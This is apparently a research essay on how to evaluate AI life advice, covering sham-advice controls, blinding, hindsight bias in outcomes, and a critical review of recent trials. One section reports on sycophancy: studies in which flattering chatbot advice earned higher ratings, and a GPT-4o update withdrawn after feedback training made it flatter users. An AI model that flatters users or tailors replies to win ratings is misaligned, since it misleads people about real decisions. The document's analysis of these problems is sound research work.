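Users can think that a text is about them and still expect little from it. The Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire measures such expectations and includes questions about how logical a treatment seems and how much improvement the person expects. People answer some items on a scale from 1 to 9 and others as a percentage.

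The best time to give the questionnaire is after users have read their advice but before they act on it. If asked earlier, users can report only their hopes for the service in general, which *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* (2026) calls "hype" to distinguish them from expectations formed after treatment. The evaluator should measure both, and leave the question about real and sham advice until after the questionnaire so that users don't start doubting the text while they rate it.

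Even a carefully designed comparison program can be less convincing than the real one. *Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control* (Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr, 2026) describes a trial in which 431 lonely adults received a short online program, a library of popular online content, or a comparison program with the same structure as the first. On the questionnaire, participants' expectations were 0.34 standard deviations higher for the real program than for the comparison program. Loneliness eight weeks later didn't differ between these two groups, so the higher expectations hadn't produced a detectable benefit.

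A smaller trial can fail to detect a gap of that size. *Patient expectations for outcome with psychological intervention for psychosis* (2026) reports no significant difference in expectancy between patients given therapy, who scored 19.6, and those given friendly conversation, who scored 18.0. That gap is also about 0.3 standard deviations, but each group had fewer than 60 people.

Such a gap can matter when the effect of the content is small. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 81 groups of psychotherapy patients in which expectations and results correlated at 0.18. If that correlation were entirely causal, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations in expectancy would change outcomes by about 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.05 standard deviations. This is negligible compared with the effects of therapy, but it is half the content effect in the earlier invented trial,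 which was 0.2 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, and report the measured gap's confidence interval.

### Human raters and AI graders

Interviewers who ask users how their new job is going can also work out which advice they received. In the psilocybin trial, raters who were supposed to be blind guessed correctly for 27 of 34 patients on day 8. Interviewers in an advice trial shouldn't see the advice, and should ask users at the start not to mention what they read. They should also record which advice they think each user received.

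Experts can stay largely blind to whether work came from an AI. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues recalculated the results of a trial in which cardiologists reviewed heart measurements made by an AI or a human specialist. The cardiologists' Bang indices were 0.07 and 0.09, and they answered "don't know" in 43% of cases. This result may not hold for written advice, because prose reveals more about its source than heart measurements do.

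If an AI grades the outcomes, it should receive only the information it needs to grade them. If it receives both a user's details and the advice, it could detect that swapped advice doesn't fit the user and lower the user's grade for that reason. The evaluator should remove references to the advice from diaries and interviews, use a fresh session for each user, and choose a different model from the one that gave the advice, in case a model favors writing like its own.

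Asking a human rater to guess the groups may influence that rater's later scores. With an AI grader, the evaluator can avoid this by having a separate copy guess from the same material. If the copy does better than chance, the evaluator can look for the remaining clues and remove them before grading begins. The people who analyze the data should also know the groups only as X and Y until they have finished.

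### Consent, debriefing and stopping rules

Researchers running an ordinary trial of swapped advice can state in the consent form that some users will get advice based on their own details and others will get advice based on someone else's, and that nobody will learn which until later. Users also have to agree that a stranger may read an edited version of their advice, which may describe their marriage or their debts even with names removed.

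Some researchers mislead people about what they might receive. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose* (2026), researchers told volunteers that they might get a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen, but they could only get psilocybin or placebo. This makes it harder for volunteers to interpret a faint sensation. An evaluator could create the same uncertainty honestly by actually using several kinds of advice, such as a generic text given to a few users.

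Debriefing should tell each user which kind of advice they had and offer the real advice to those who had the sham. Debriefing users after the last questionnaire is convenient for the evaluator but may be too late for a user whose job offer expires next week. Anyone about to take a hard-to-reverse step should be able to find out immediately which kind they had, and the evaluator should still include them in the analysis.

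Trials of digital programs have often paid too little attention to harm. Kaveladze and colleagues had no stopping rules, and although no participant reported harm, they didn't specifically ask about it in their questionnaires. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) call for researchers to define harmful events, say how they will monitor them and set thresholds for action. Kuta's therapy chatbot detected messages about self-harm and directed users to a helpline. In an advice trial, a person should also step in when a user sends such a message, whichever group the user is in.

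For less urgent harms, such as losing a job or running up serious debt, an independent monitor can compare the groups. Suppose the rule is to pause the trial if at least 10 of the first 12 serious harms occur in the same group. If the groups were equal in size and the advice made no difference, this would happen about 4% of the time. The monitor should apply the rule to both groups, since real advice can also be more dangerous than sham advice, especially if users follow it more often.

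Even with these protections, some decisions are too serious for sham advice, such as whether to leave a violent partner, stop taking medication, refuse surgery or give up custody of a child. In these cases, the evaluator can check the AI's descriptions with a matching test and its predictions with sealed forecasts, while the user gets help from a qualified person.

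## Choosing outcomes that hindsight cannot rewrite

A trial with convincing sham advice can still mislead if it ends by asking users whether the advice was right. By then they have lived with their decision for months, and retrospective rationalization may have changed their view of what they wanted or how well things went. This can happen after either real or sham advice, so it doesn't necessarily favor one, but it can hide a difference between them. Suppose real advice leads people to jobs that suit them six points better, on a 100-point scale, than the jobs people take after sham advice. If rationalization leads the people in the worse jobs to rate them three points too high, the groups' ratings will differ by only three points, and the evaluator will need four times as many users to detect the difference.

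### How people come to prefer what they chose

The classic experiment is in Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Brehm asked 225 women students to rate eight products, such as a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, most could choose between two of the products. He boxed the chosen product and put it with the student's belongings. Later, with the products out of sight, the student rated all eight again.

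When students had first rated the two products about one point apart, the chosen one's rating later rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected one's fell by 0.66. When the first ratings were about two and a half points apart, the chosen one rose by 0.38 and the rejected one fell by 0.24. These figures are adjusted for regression to the mean and come from students who read nothing more about the products between ratings. Students who got a product as a gift, without choosing it, liked it no better afterwards. Brehm's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A student who has just given up a good radio can ease that discomfort by deciding that the radio wasn't so good.

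Psychologists repeated this kind of experiment for fifty years, with similar results. Then Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, proved that the method would produce the effect even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose 100 people each rate two job offers 7 out of 10, but their ratings are rough. Half of them actually like the first job at 7.5 and the second at 6.5, and the other half feel the opposite way. Everyone takes the job they prefer. When they rate the jobs again, the chosen ones average 7.5 and the rejected ones 6.5. The one-point gap comes from preferences they already had, which the first ratings missed.

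Brehm also left out the 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. Many of them had probably preferred it all along, so their second ratings would have tended to reverse the first. Dropping them made the remaining students' second ratings agree more closely with their first, while the gift group still included people like those he dropped. Brehm noted that the 48 students' ratings had, if anything, also shifted toward what they chose, but Chen and Risen's argument predicts that too.

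Chen and Risen tested the argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places apart. The other half made the same choice after the second ranking and didn't know beforehand that they would have to. The prints they later chose and rejected still moved 1.75 places apart. The 0.45-place difference between the groups could be an effect of choosing or chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sizable effect.

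An evaluator can make the same mistake with users who follow advice. People who take a job after a chatbot recommends it probably liked the job more than their first rating suggested, so their rating may rise later even if neither the advice nor hindsight changed their opinion. This is another reason to compare everyone who got the recommendation with everyone who didn't, whether or not they took the job.

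### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show how poorly people can report on their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

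Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they later said they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. They were no better at catching the swap when the two faces looked very different.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fit only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) extended the work to the taste of jam and the smell of tea.

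The trick also gets around Chen and Risen's objection. In a 2013 study by Johansson and colleagues, the researchers passed off faces people had rejected as the ones they had chosen. People later chose those faces more often and rated them as more attractive. Their original preferences would have pushed them the other way, so believing they had chosen a face seems to have made them like it more. Such changes may last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which 39 students rated 80 vacation destinations and chose between similar ones, and reports that the effect was still there three years later.

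Someone will remember whether she took a job, but she may not remember why. If she took it for the money and the pay is disappointing, she may sincerely say that she took it because the work was more interesting. She may also misremember what the chatbot told her, so the evaluator should keep a copy of the advice instead of asking her to recall it.

### Giving the adviser the credit

People who have talked themselves into liking something may not realize it, and may look for another explanation. *The illusion of external agency* (Gilbert et al., 2000) reports three experiments that tested this, and *The Vagaries of Religious Experience* (Gilbert, 2005) describes one of them. Women picked their teammate by choosing one of four folders at random, but all four held the same biography, of someone not particularly likeable or trustworthy. The women then read three other biographies and rated their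 own teammate above the rest. The experimenter then falsely confessed to using a subliminal message to steer them toward the best teammate. The women generally believed that the message had influenced their choice.

In the other experiments, which involved music and a stuffed animal, participants who had the chance to generate their own satisfaction were especially likely to think that someone understood their musical taste or had meant well in giving them the toy. According to *The illusion of external agency*, a post from the International Association for the Study of Pain, participants in each experiment knew that an outside agent had two of three qualities (insight, influence and good intentions) and had to judge whether it had the third. The agents included an electronic device.

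A chatbot's user knows that it influenced her and probably assumes that its makers meant it to help, so if she ends up happy, she may conclude that it also had insight. Even a chatbot that picked at random between two equally suitable jobs could get credit for insight. A year later, its users might have made a friend at work or come to enjoy the commute, and they could say that it knew what was right for them, whichever job it had picked.

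A marriage matters much more than a teammate or a toy, and people may find it harder to talk themselves into liking a bad marriage. Levitt compared people's own reports with their friends' and found little sign that people exaggerated their happiness after important decisions. But a user can report her happiness accurately and still be wrong about what caused it.

### Outcomes that are harder to rewrite

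The evaluator can limit the influence of hindsight in four ways, which work best together. The first requires few resources but still relies on the user's honesty and memory, while the last relies on neither.

Before seeing any advice, users write down what would count as success and how much each part matters. A woman considering a new job might give 50 points to being home by six at least three days a week, 30 to earning as much as she does now, and 20 to having a colleague she enjoys talking to. If a year later she has the evenings and the colleague but earns less, the score is 70. She has to write the criteria first because a chatbot that recommends the job may also persuade her that professional growth matters more than her evenings.

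People leave important things out of their criteria, such as whether the boss shouts. They also change their priorities for good reasons, such as having a baby. The evaluator can let users revise their criteria at the end and report a second score, but should keep the original score as the main result. Both scores still rely on the user's own report of how often she gets home by six.

**Repeated short reports.** A user who answers "How was work today?" every evening for two weeks has less to remember than one who sums up a year. The question shouldn't mention the advice or the decision. Howard and colleagues' statin trial collected symptom scores daily in this way. Averaging several reports also removes some random variation. If scores on any two days have a correlation of ρ across users, then

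variance of a user's average over k days = variance of a single day's score × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k.

With ρ = 0.4 and 14 days, the variance falls to 44% of its original value, so the trial needs fewer than half as many users. But belief can still raise the scores, and users may skip the question on their worst days. Pleasant days also don't prove that a decision was good, since a pleasant job can have poor prospects.

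**Reports from friends.** Before the trial, each user names a friend who sees them often. The evaluator asks this friend the same questions before the advice and some months after it, without mentioning advice. As in a matching test, the questions should be about things the friend has witnessed, such as how often the user has canceled plans because of work. A friend who doesn't know which advice the user got has no reason to defend it. But friends have their own opinions, especially if they dislike the user's partner, and much of what they know comes from the user. They also can't observe some outcomes, such as how well the user sleeps.

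Hindsight can't alter a payroll record or a bank balance. With users' permission, an evaluator can find out how long they kept a job, what they earned and how much they saved. But these records don't show whether any of this was good for the person. Someone who quits after three months may have made a mistake or received a better offer, and someone who stays for ten years may be afraid to leave. Savings can grow because a person has stopped going to the dentist. Written criteria help because they show which result each user wanted.

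Belief can also affect how long someone keeps a job, so the evaluator still needs a group with sham advice.

Evaluators can rationalize as well, by deciding after the trial which outcome mattered. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes and the advice affects none of them, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Evaluators should therefore name the main outcome, and which direction counts as better, before collecting any data.

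### Comparing financial advice with an economic model

For some questions, an evaluator can judge advice without asking its users anything. *AI Financial Advice* (2026), by Taha Choukhmane and Tim de Silva with two colleagues, compares chatbots' recommendations with those of economic models. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) explains that the researchers had 1,000 people write prompts describing their situation and asking how much to save and how to invest. They then simulated people's lives from age 22 to 90, including pay, taxes and job losses. They repeatedly sent prompts from real people in similar situations to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and turned the replies into the simulated people's financial decisions.

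The advice brought the simulated people closer to what standard models recommend. They saved during their working years, invested heavily in diversified stock funds and held fewer stocks after 45. Many retired with more than $1 million. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that around 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 in savings. This comparison makes the chatbots look better than it should, because the simulated people followed every recommendation until retirement, while the real people reported their savings at the time.

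The comparison also revealed faults that users might never notice. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the chatbots told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. The chatbots also let the balance between stocks and safer investments drift, and recommended spending retirement savings too slowly. Prompts from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people with high literacy, even with the same income and investment returns. Users can't detect such a gap without seeing the advice other people get.

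The benchmark comes from life-cycle models, which work out how people should spread their spending over their lives. In the simplest textbook version, a person chooses how much to spend each year, c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, to maximize the expected value of

u(c₀) + β × u(c₁) + β² × u(c₂) + …

without spending more than their lifetime resources. Here u is the satisfaction from a year's spending, and β is the weight they give to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's. Each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before, so someone who values both years equally does better spending $40,000 in each than $70,000 in one and $10,000 in the other. That is why the models recommend saving while working and drawing on savings in retirement.

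The right answer therefore depends on what the economist assumes about the person's patience and attitude to risk, and about future wages, investment returns, taxes and life expectancy. A retiree who spends her savings slowly looks mistaken in a model that ignores her wish to leave money to her children. More wealth at 60 is not always better either, because the person may have spent too little at 30.

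The advice given to women shows how much these assumptions matter. Following advice based on women's prompts led to nearly $60,000 less wealth at age 60 than following advice based on men's. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in what women and men wrote. The rest came from the chatbots recommending fewer stocks when the researchers labeled the same prompt as a woman's. This could be bias, or a reasonable guess based on differences in life expectancy and income risk. An evaluator can't tell which without first deciding how advice should vary between people, and Choukhmane told Vereckey that no clear benchmarks exist for this.

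Chatbots may also agree with economists because they have learned from the same texts. De Silva notes that much of the models' training text says that people don't save enough. If that view is wrong for some users, the chatbot and the benchmark could share the error.

The simulation shows how good the advice would be if people followed it, but not whether they would follow it or how they would feel. Because no real user has to believe the advice, belief can't affect the result. But there is no accepted economic model for deciding whether to leave a husband, so an evaluator could check only parts of that advice, such as whether the user could afford the rent alone.

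### Why a thumbs-up is the weakest outcome

Users often press the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply within seconds, before they have acted on the advice. These ratings reflect how the reply reads rather than how the advice turned out, and they come only from users who choose to rate.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people that compared sycophantic and less agreeable advice about conflicts with others. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated it higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

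The researchers measured intentions, not what happened to the relationships, and some relationships may be better left alone. Still, a company that chose between these chatbots by user ratings would have picked the sycophantic one without knowing which gave better advice.

The problem gets worse when developers train models on such ratings. If agreeable replies get a thumbs-up 70% of the time and frank ones 55%, training favors the agreeable ones, even if the frank ones leave more people better off. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.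 Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Relationship advice may be especially vulnerable, since Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of such conversations with Claude.

### Whether later feedback solves the problem

Developers could instead ask for feedback once people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They argue that people who rate advice immediately have to guess its consequences, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. In their method, raters first see a simulation of what would happen if someone followed the advice. They tested it on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and the resulting models served users better than models trained on immediate feedback.

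This should work well when the outcome plainly shows whether the advice was wrong. For example, someone who bought a television because a chatbot said it had a certain feature can see if the feature is missing. But someone who took a new job on a chatbot's advice can't see how staying in her old one would have gone. She may also have made the best of the new job and credited the chatbot, as Gilbert's volunteers credited the subliminal message.

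A user's feedback would still reward a chatbot for pleasing her, even if she gave it after the outcome. A chatbot trained on such feedback could learn to recommend whatever people find easiest to accept afterwards, or to give advice that no result can contradict, such as "This will teach you what you really want."

Training on records would create different problems. A chatbot rewarded whenever a user stayed in a job for a year would learn to tell everyone to stay. To reward good judgment, developers would have to randomly vary the recommendation among people for whom both options were reasonable, then compare how well the people in each group met the criteria they had written beforehand. Hindsight would largely not affect this feedback, because users would have set the criteria before anyone knew the result. But collecting it would require thousands of users and perhaps a year, by which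 time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

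## What trials of AI advice have shown so far

The trial that comes closest to testing ordinary AI life advice took place in Britain in July 2025. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describe it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Their main result is that about 75% of people followed a chatbot's advice after one conversation, but comparison with the control group makes the advice look less successful than that figure suggests.

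### The UK AI Security Institute trial

The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being, chose one of three areas (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about problems in it, such as whether they felt undervalued at work. They then had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, one of the most popular chatbot models at the time.

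The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, participants discussed a personal problem with the chatbot. These eight groups covered every combination of three choices (a 2×2×2 design): whether the chatbot had detailed or minimal safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it had access to background details about the user. The ninth, a control group of about 256 people, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Everyone repeated the questionnaires right after the chat. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, answered them again and said whether they had followed the advice.

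The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items, on subjects from anxiety and sleep to work and social life, into one well-being score, with one unit equal to roughly one standard deviation. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (95% interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Talking about a problem had no detectable lasting advantage over talking about a hobby.

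### How the same data could have looked like a success

Three quarters of users followed the advice. Followers rated its value a point higher on a five-point scale than non-followers did, and their well-being improved more. The hobby group showed much the same pattern, so these results don't by themselves show that the advice worked. If the researchers had left out that group, a company could have presented the results as proof that it did.

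| | Advice on a personal problem | Chat about a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Followers' extra rating of the advice's value, out of five | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being right after the chat | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Followers' extra gain in well-being at follow-up | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People who followed suggestions about a hobby were just as convinced that the advice had made them feel better. The wording of the question, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", may also have encouraged people to agree.

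The timing of the gains is another reason for doubt. People who later said they had followed the advice had already improved more than the others by the end of the chat, before they could have acted on it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. They also suggest that some participants may have reported both because they thought the researchers expected it.

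The 16-point gap between the groups in following advice is better evidence that the advice influenced people, because users were randomly assigned to the groups. But the groups reported on different suggestions. The chatbot gave less advice in hobby chats, so those users had fewer suggestions to follow, and trying a new recipe may be easier or harder than going to bed earlier. Some people would also have gone to bed earlier without the advice. A fairer test would show each user a mixed list of actions recommended to them and actions recommended to someone with a similar problem, then ask which they had taken. If users had taken 50% of their own recommended actions and 40% of the other person's, the advice would account for about 10 of the 50 points.

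### Whether users knew the chatbot had their details

Of the three features the researchers varied, only access to personal details detectably affected whether users said they followed the advice. When the chatbot had details such as the user's demographics and questionnaire scores, 77.7% of users said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. This could be a content effect, if the details made the advice more suitable, or a belief effect, if users trusted the chatbot more because it seemed to know them.

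The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI and should treat its advice with caution. Their paper doesn't mention telling anyone whether the chatbot had their details. If they told no one, the four-point gain can't come from a "personalized" label, which makes this a better test than an open comparison. But users could still work out that the chatbot had seen their answers if it mentioned their age or poor sleep. The researchers don't report whether users believed it had, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better advice.

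The chatbots without the extra details also had quite a lot of information about the user. The instructions published with the paper show that every chatbot received the user's topic and an answer the user had given about it, and users could add whatever they liked during the 20-minute conversation. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding background details to a conversation about a known problem. It provides little evidence about the difference between advice for the user and advice for a stranger.

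The effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 8 percentage points. A 2×2×2 design can test seven effects, three for single features and four for their combinations. If none were real and the seven tests were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero about 30% of the time. Giving chatbots personal details also raised users' well-being at follow-up by 0.05, but those users still did no better than the hobby group.

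A test with repeated conversations found no comparable benefit from personalization. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind analyzed results from 992 people who completed five consecutive days of conversations with a chatbot about relationships. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey the user had filled in, and a third had neither. Users rated the chatbot as more useful with each session, but ratings of the personalized versions rose no more than ratings of the third version.

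On the first day, users of both personalized versions were less inclined to take the advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have felt intrusive because it seemed to know people too soon. But the version with memory had no stored memories yet, only the same instructions to personalize its replies, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the difference. A change in a chatbot's manner can therefore affect how people receive its advice even when it has no additional information about them.

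The DeepMind researchers didn't tell users which group they were in until the end, but users still noticed the personalization, rating the personalized versions 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations more personalized than the plain one. Users in the UK trial may have noticed too, although their chatbots used the details differently. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, varies a narrower kind of information. Its control chatbot receives users' written reflections, mood ratings and summaries of past chats, but no physiological data. If the other chatbot mentioned users' heart rates, even this comparison would mix the effect of the advice's content with the effect of users' belief in it.

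### A well-being app compared with a waiting list

Several weeks of use might do more than a single conversation. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks with users about their feelings and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting a friend. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to the app or a waiting list.

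After six weeks, positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher in the app group. Loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing also changed slightly in the app's favor. Negative mood, depression, anxiety, stress and confidence about academic work did not change detectably.

All of these outcomes were self-reported, and everyone knew who had the app. The researchers introduced it to students as a "science-based well-being app", which probably raised their expectations, and comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look better than it is. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects of general engagement, perceived support or participants' guesses about what the researchers hoped to find. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

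Six of the 12 outcomes were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. But the outcomes overlap, because a student who feels a little more cheerful, or wants to please the researchers, will tend to give better answers about loneliness, resilience and belonging too. The smallest of the six p-values for change over time was 0.02, so none would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 tests. Most likely, students came to describe themselves slightly more positively overall, because of an unknown mixture of the content and their belief in it.

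Of the students who described using the app, 58% mentioned better well-being without being asked. But the British participants who had only discussed hobbies also credited the advice with making them feel better, so such comments can't show that the app's content was responsible.

### Expert ratings without users

Some studies keep users' expectations from affecting the results by asking other people to judge the advice. In November 2026, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, mostly at Google, published one such study about health coaching. A language model wrote two 12-week plans for each of 49 people, based on data from their fitness trackers. For one of the plans, it also received a simulation of how the person's body might respond to more steps, sleep or exercise. Five lifestyle coaches compared every pair without knowing which plan was which, and preferred the plan written with the simulation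 in 71.4% of 245 evaluations.

The plans that the researchers call "generic" also used each person's own tracker data. The coaches were therefore judging whether a simulation improved a plan that was already personal, so this result doesn't show that tailored advice beats generic advice.

They could also see how the plans differed, even with the labels hidden. They judged that 73.5% of the simulation-based plans, but only 5.7% of the others, contrasted the benefits of changing with what would happen otherwise. They also thought the simulation-based plans gave a more compelling reason to change. A forecast of becoming two years "younger" may well motivate people whether or not it is correct. Clinicians who reviewed the plans considered some forecasts too optimistic, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulation learned from observational data, which can't establish what would happen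 if someone changed their habits.

Nobody followed any of the plans. In 71.0% of evaluations, the coaches also predicted that people would be more likely to stick to the simulation-based plan, but this was only their opinion. Because the same five coaches judged all 49 cases, the 245 evaluations provide less information than 245 independent ones would. The finding that most of the coaches preferred the simulation-based plan in 43 of the 49 cases is more convincing, though all five might share preferences that users don't have.

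In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AI advice with popular human advice. They took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and asked 161 people to rate the top-voted reply, another highly rated reply, and answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The AI answers scored better on effectiveness, clarity, support and fit to the person. The raters were online workers with jobs such as teacher, personal trainer or human resources manager. The researchers call them experts but concede that they may not technically be experts.

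Raters didn't see who had written each reply, but they flagged the AI answers as AI far more often than the human ones. Recognizing AI didn't stop them from preferring the AI answers. It might even have contributed to that preference, because the study can't separate a preference for the advice from a preference for AI.

The AI answers' lead grew when raters considered long-term benefit. But their instructions were to imagine someone following the advice consistently for months, which leaves out much of what makes self-discipline hard. In a second experiment, an AI edited the top Reddit replies, and the edited versions scored much better than the originals. They were also longer, averaging 317 words instead of 113. The editing may have improved the advice, its presentation or both. None of the people who had asked for help reported whether any reply worked.

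### When ratings and behavior differ

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that measured both what people thought of advice and what they did with real money. Participants were asked how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone. The analysis covers 572 people, including the human advisers.

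Participants rated the AI's advice about 0.9 standard deviations higher in quality than human advice, and rated the AI more trustworthy by about the same amount. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, but these differences could be due to chance. The trial doesn't rule out an effect, because the results are compatible with AI advice having done anything from lowering average donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1, compared with no advice.

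The advice itself helps explain the gap between ratings and decisions. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, yet people rated the AI much higher. The AI wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for human advisers, gave reasons more often and agreed with people more. Any of these differences could have raised its ratings, even if its recommendations were no better.

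Blinding also proved difficult. Maier and colleagues promised participants that the study involved no deception, but only 64% of those advised by a human believed this promise. The main results were the same among those who believed it, which is reassuring, though they may have differed from those who didn't.

A healthcare trial suggests that doctors' behavior can improve while patients' satisfaction falls. In the trial, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. Their doctors prescribed less in categories where overuse is common and ordered more tests, which the researchers consider consistent with better care. But these patients reported lower satisfaction and less willingness to follow medical advice, although some of those survey estimates are imprecise. An evaluator who looked only at satisfaction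 would have concluded that the chatbot did harm.

Other trials stop measuring too soon to detect such a difference. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment, offered to 5,960 adults, that compared specialized chatbots with one that had minimal instructions. The chatbot with minimal instructions is a much better control than a waiting list, because everyone talked to an AI. Users of the specialized chatbots more often felt prepared for a medical appointment, but they answered immediately after the chat, before they could find out whether they were prepared.

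People's preferences beforehand also matter. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. The study tested emotional support, not advice, and people who choose AI may differ in other ways. Still, a chatbot will probably get higher ratings in a trial that recruits keen chatbot users than it would from the public.

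### The studies compared

The table treats expectancy strictly, as how much users expected the advice or support to help them. General attitudes to AI don't count.

| Study | Comparison | Who was blind | Expectancy measured? | Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Hobby chat; same chatbot without extra details | Nobody to the topic; users apparently not told about the details | No, only confidence in the advice after the chat | Self-reported following and well-being after 2–3 weeks | One session on a problem did no more for average well-being than a hobby chat |
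| Akbulut and colleagues | Same chatbot without personalization | Users not told their group, but many noticed | No, only comfort with asking an AI | Daily self-reports | Personalization didn't make advice seem more useful |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | Nobody | No | Self-reports over six weeks | Offering the app slightly improved some self-reports |
| Lee and colleagues (health coaching) | Plans without a simulation | Coaches and clinicians | No users took part | Professionals' preferences | Simulations made plans more appealing to coaches |
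| Kumar and colleagues | Popular Reddit replies | Raters, who often recognized AI | No advice seekers took part | Raters' opinions | AI replies made a better impression |
| Maier and colleagues | Human advice; no advice | Nobody | No, only attitudes to AI | Ratings and a decision about money | Much higher ratings came without a detectable change in decisions |
| Shi and colleagues | Human or AI partner, whatever people had chosen | Nobody | Yes, beliefs about each partner's support | Ratings right after a five-minute chat | AI's advantage in ratings depended on who had wanted an AI |

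None of the seven trials gave users advice written for somebody else, and none varied the content of the advice separately from users' beliefs about it. The effect of AI life advice's content on people's lives is therefore still unmeasured.

### Objections to the null result

Participants in the UK trial had only 20 minutes with the chatbot, whereas people often return to one for weeks, tell it how things went and ask what to do next. In Kuta's three-week trial, ordinary ChatGPT lowered depression scores compared with a group that had to wait. But everyone in that trial knew which group they were in, and the DeepMind study shows that ratings can rise day after day without personalization adding anything. Longer use could produce real benefits or only more favorable opinions. A longer trial would need a control as demanding as the hobby chat to distinguish the two.

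The UK trial also used an old model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the systems of late 2026 are far more capable. Raters in the Reddit study preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on most measures, so a newer model doesn't automatically make a better impression. But those ratings don't show whether the advice led to good outcomes, and the UK trial doesn't rule out that a stronger model would recognize a bad career move that GPT-4o would have missed.

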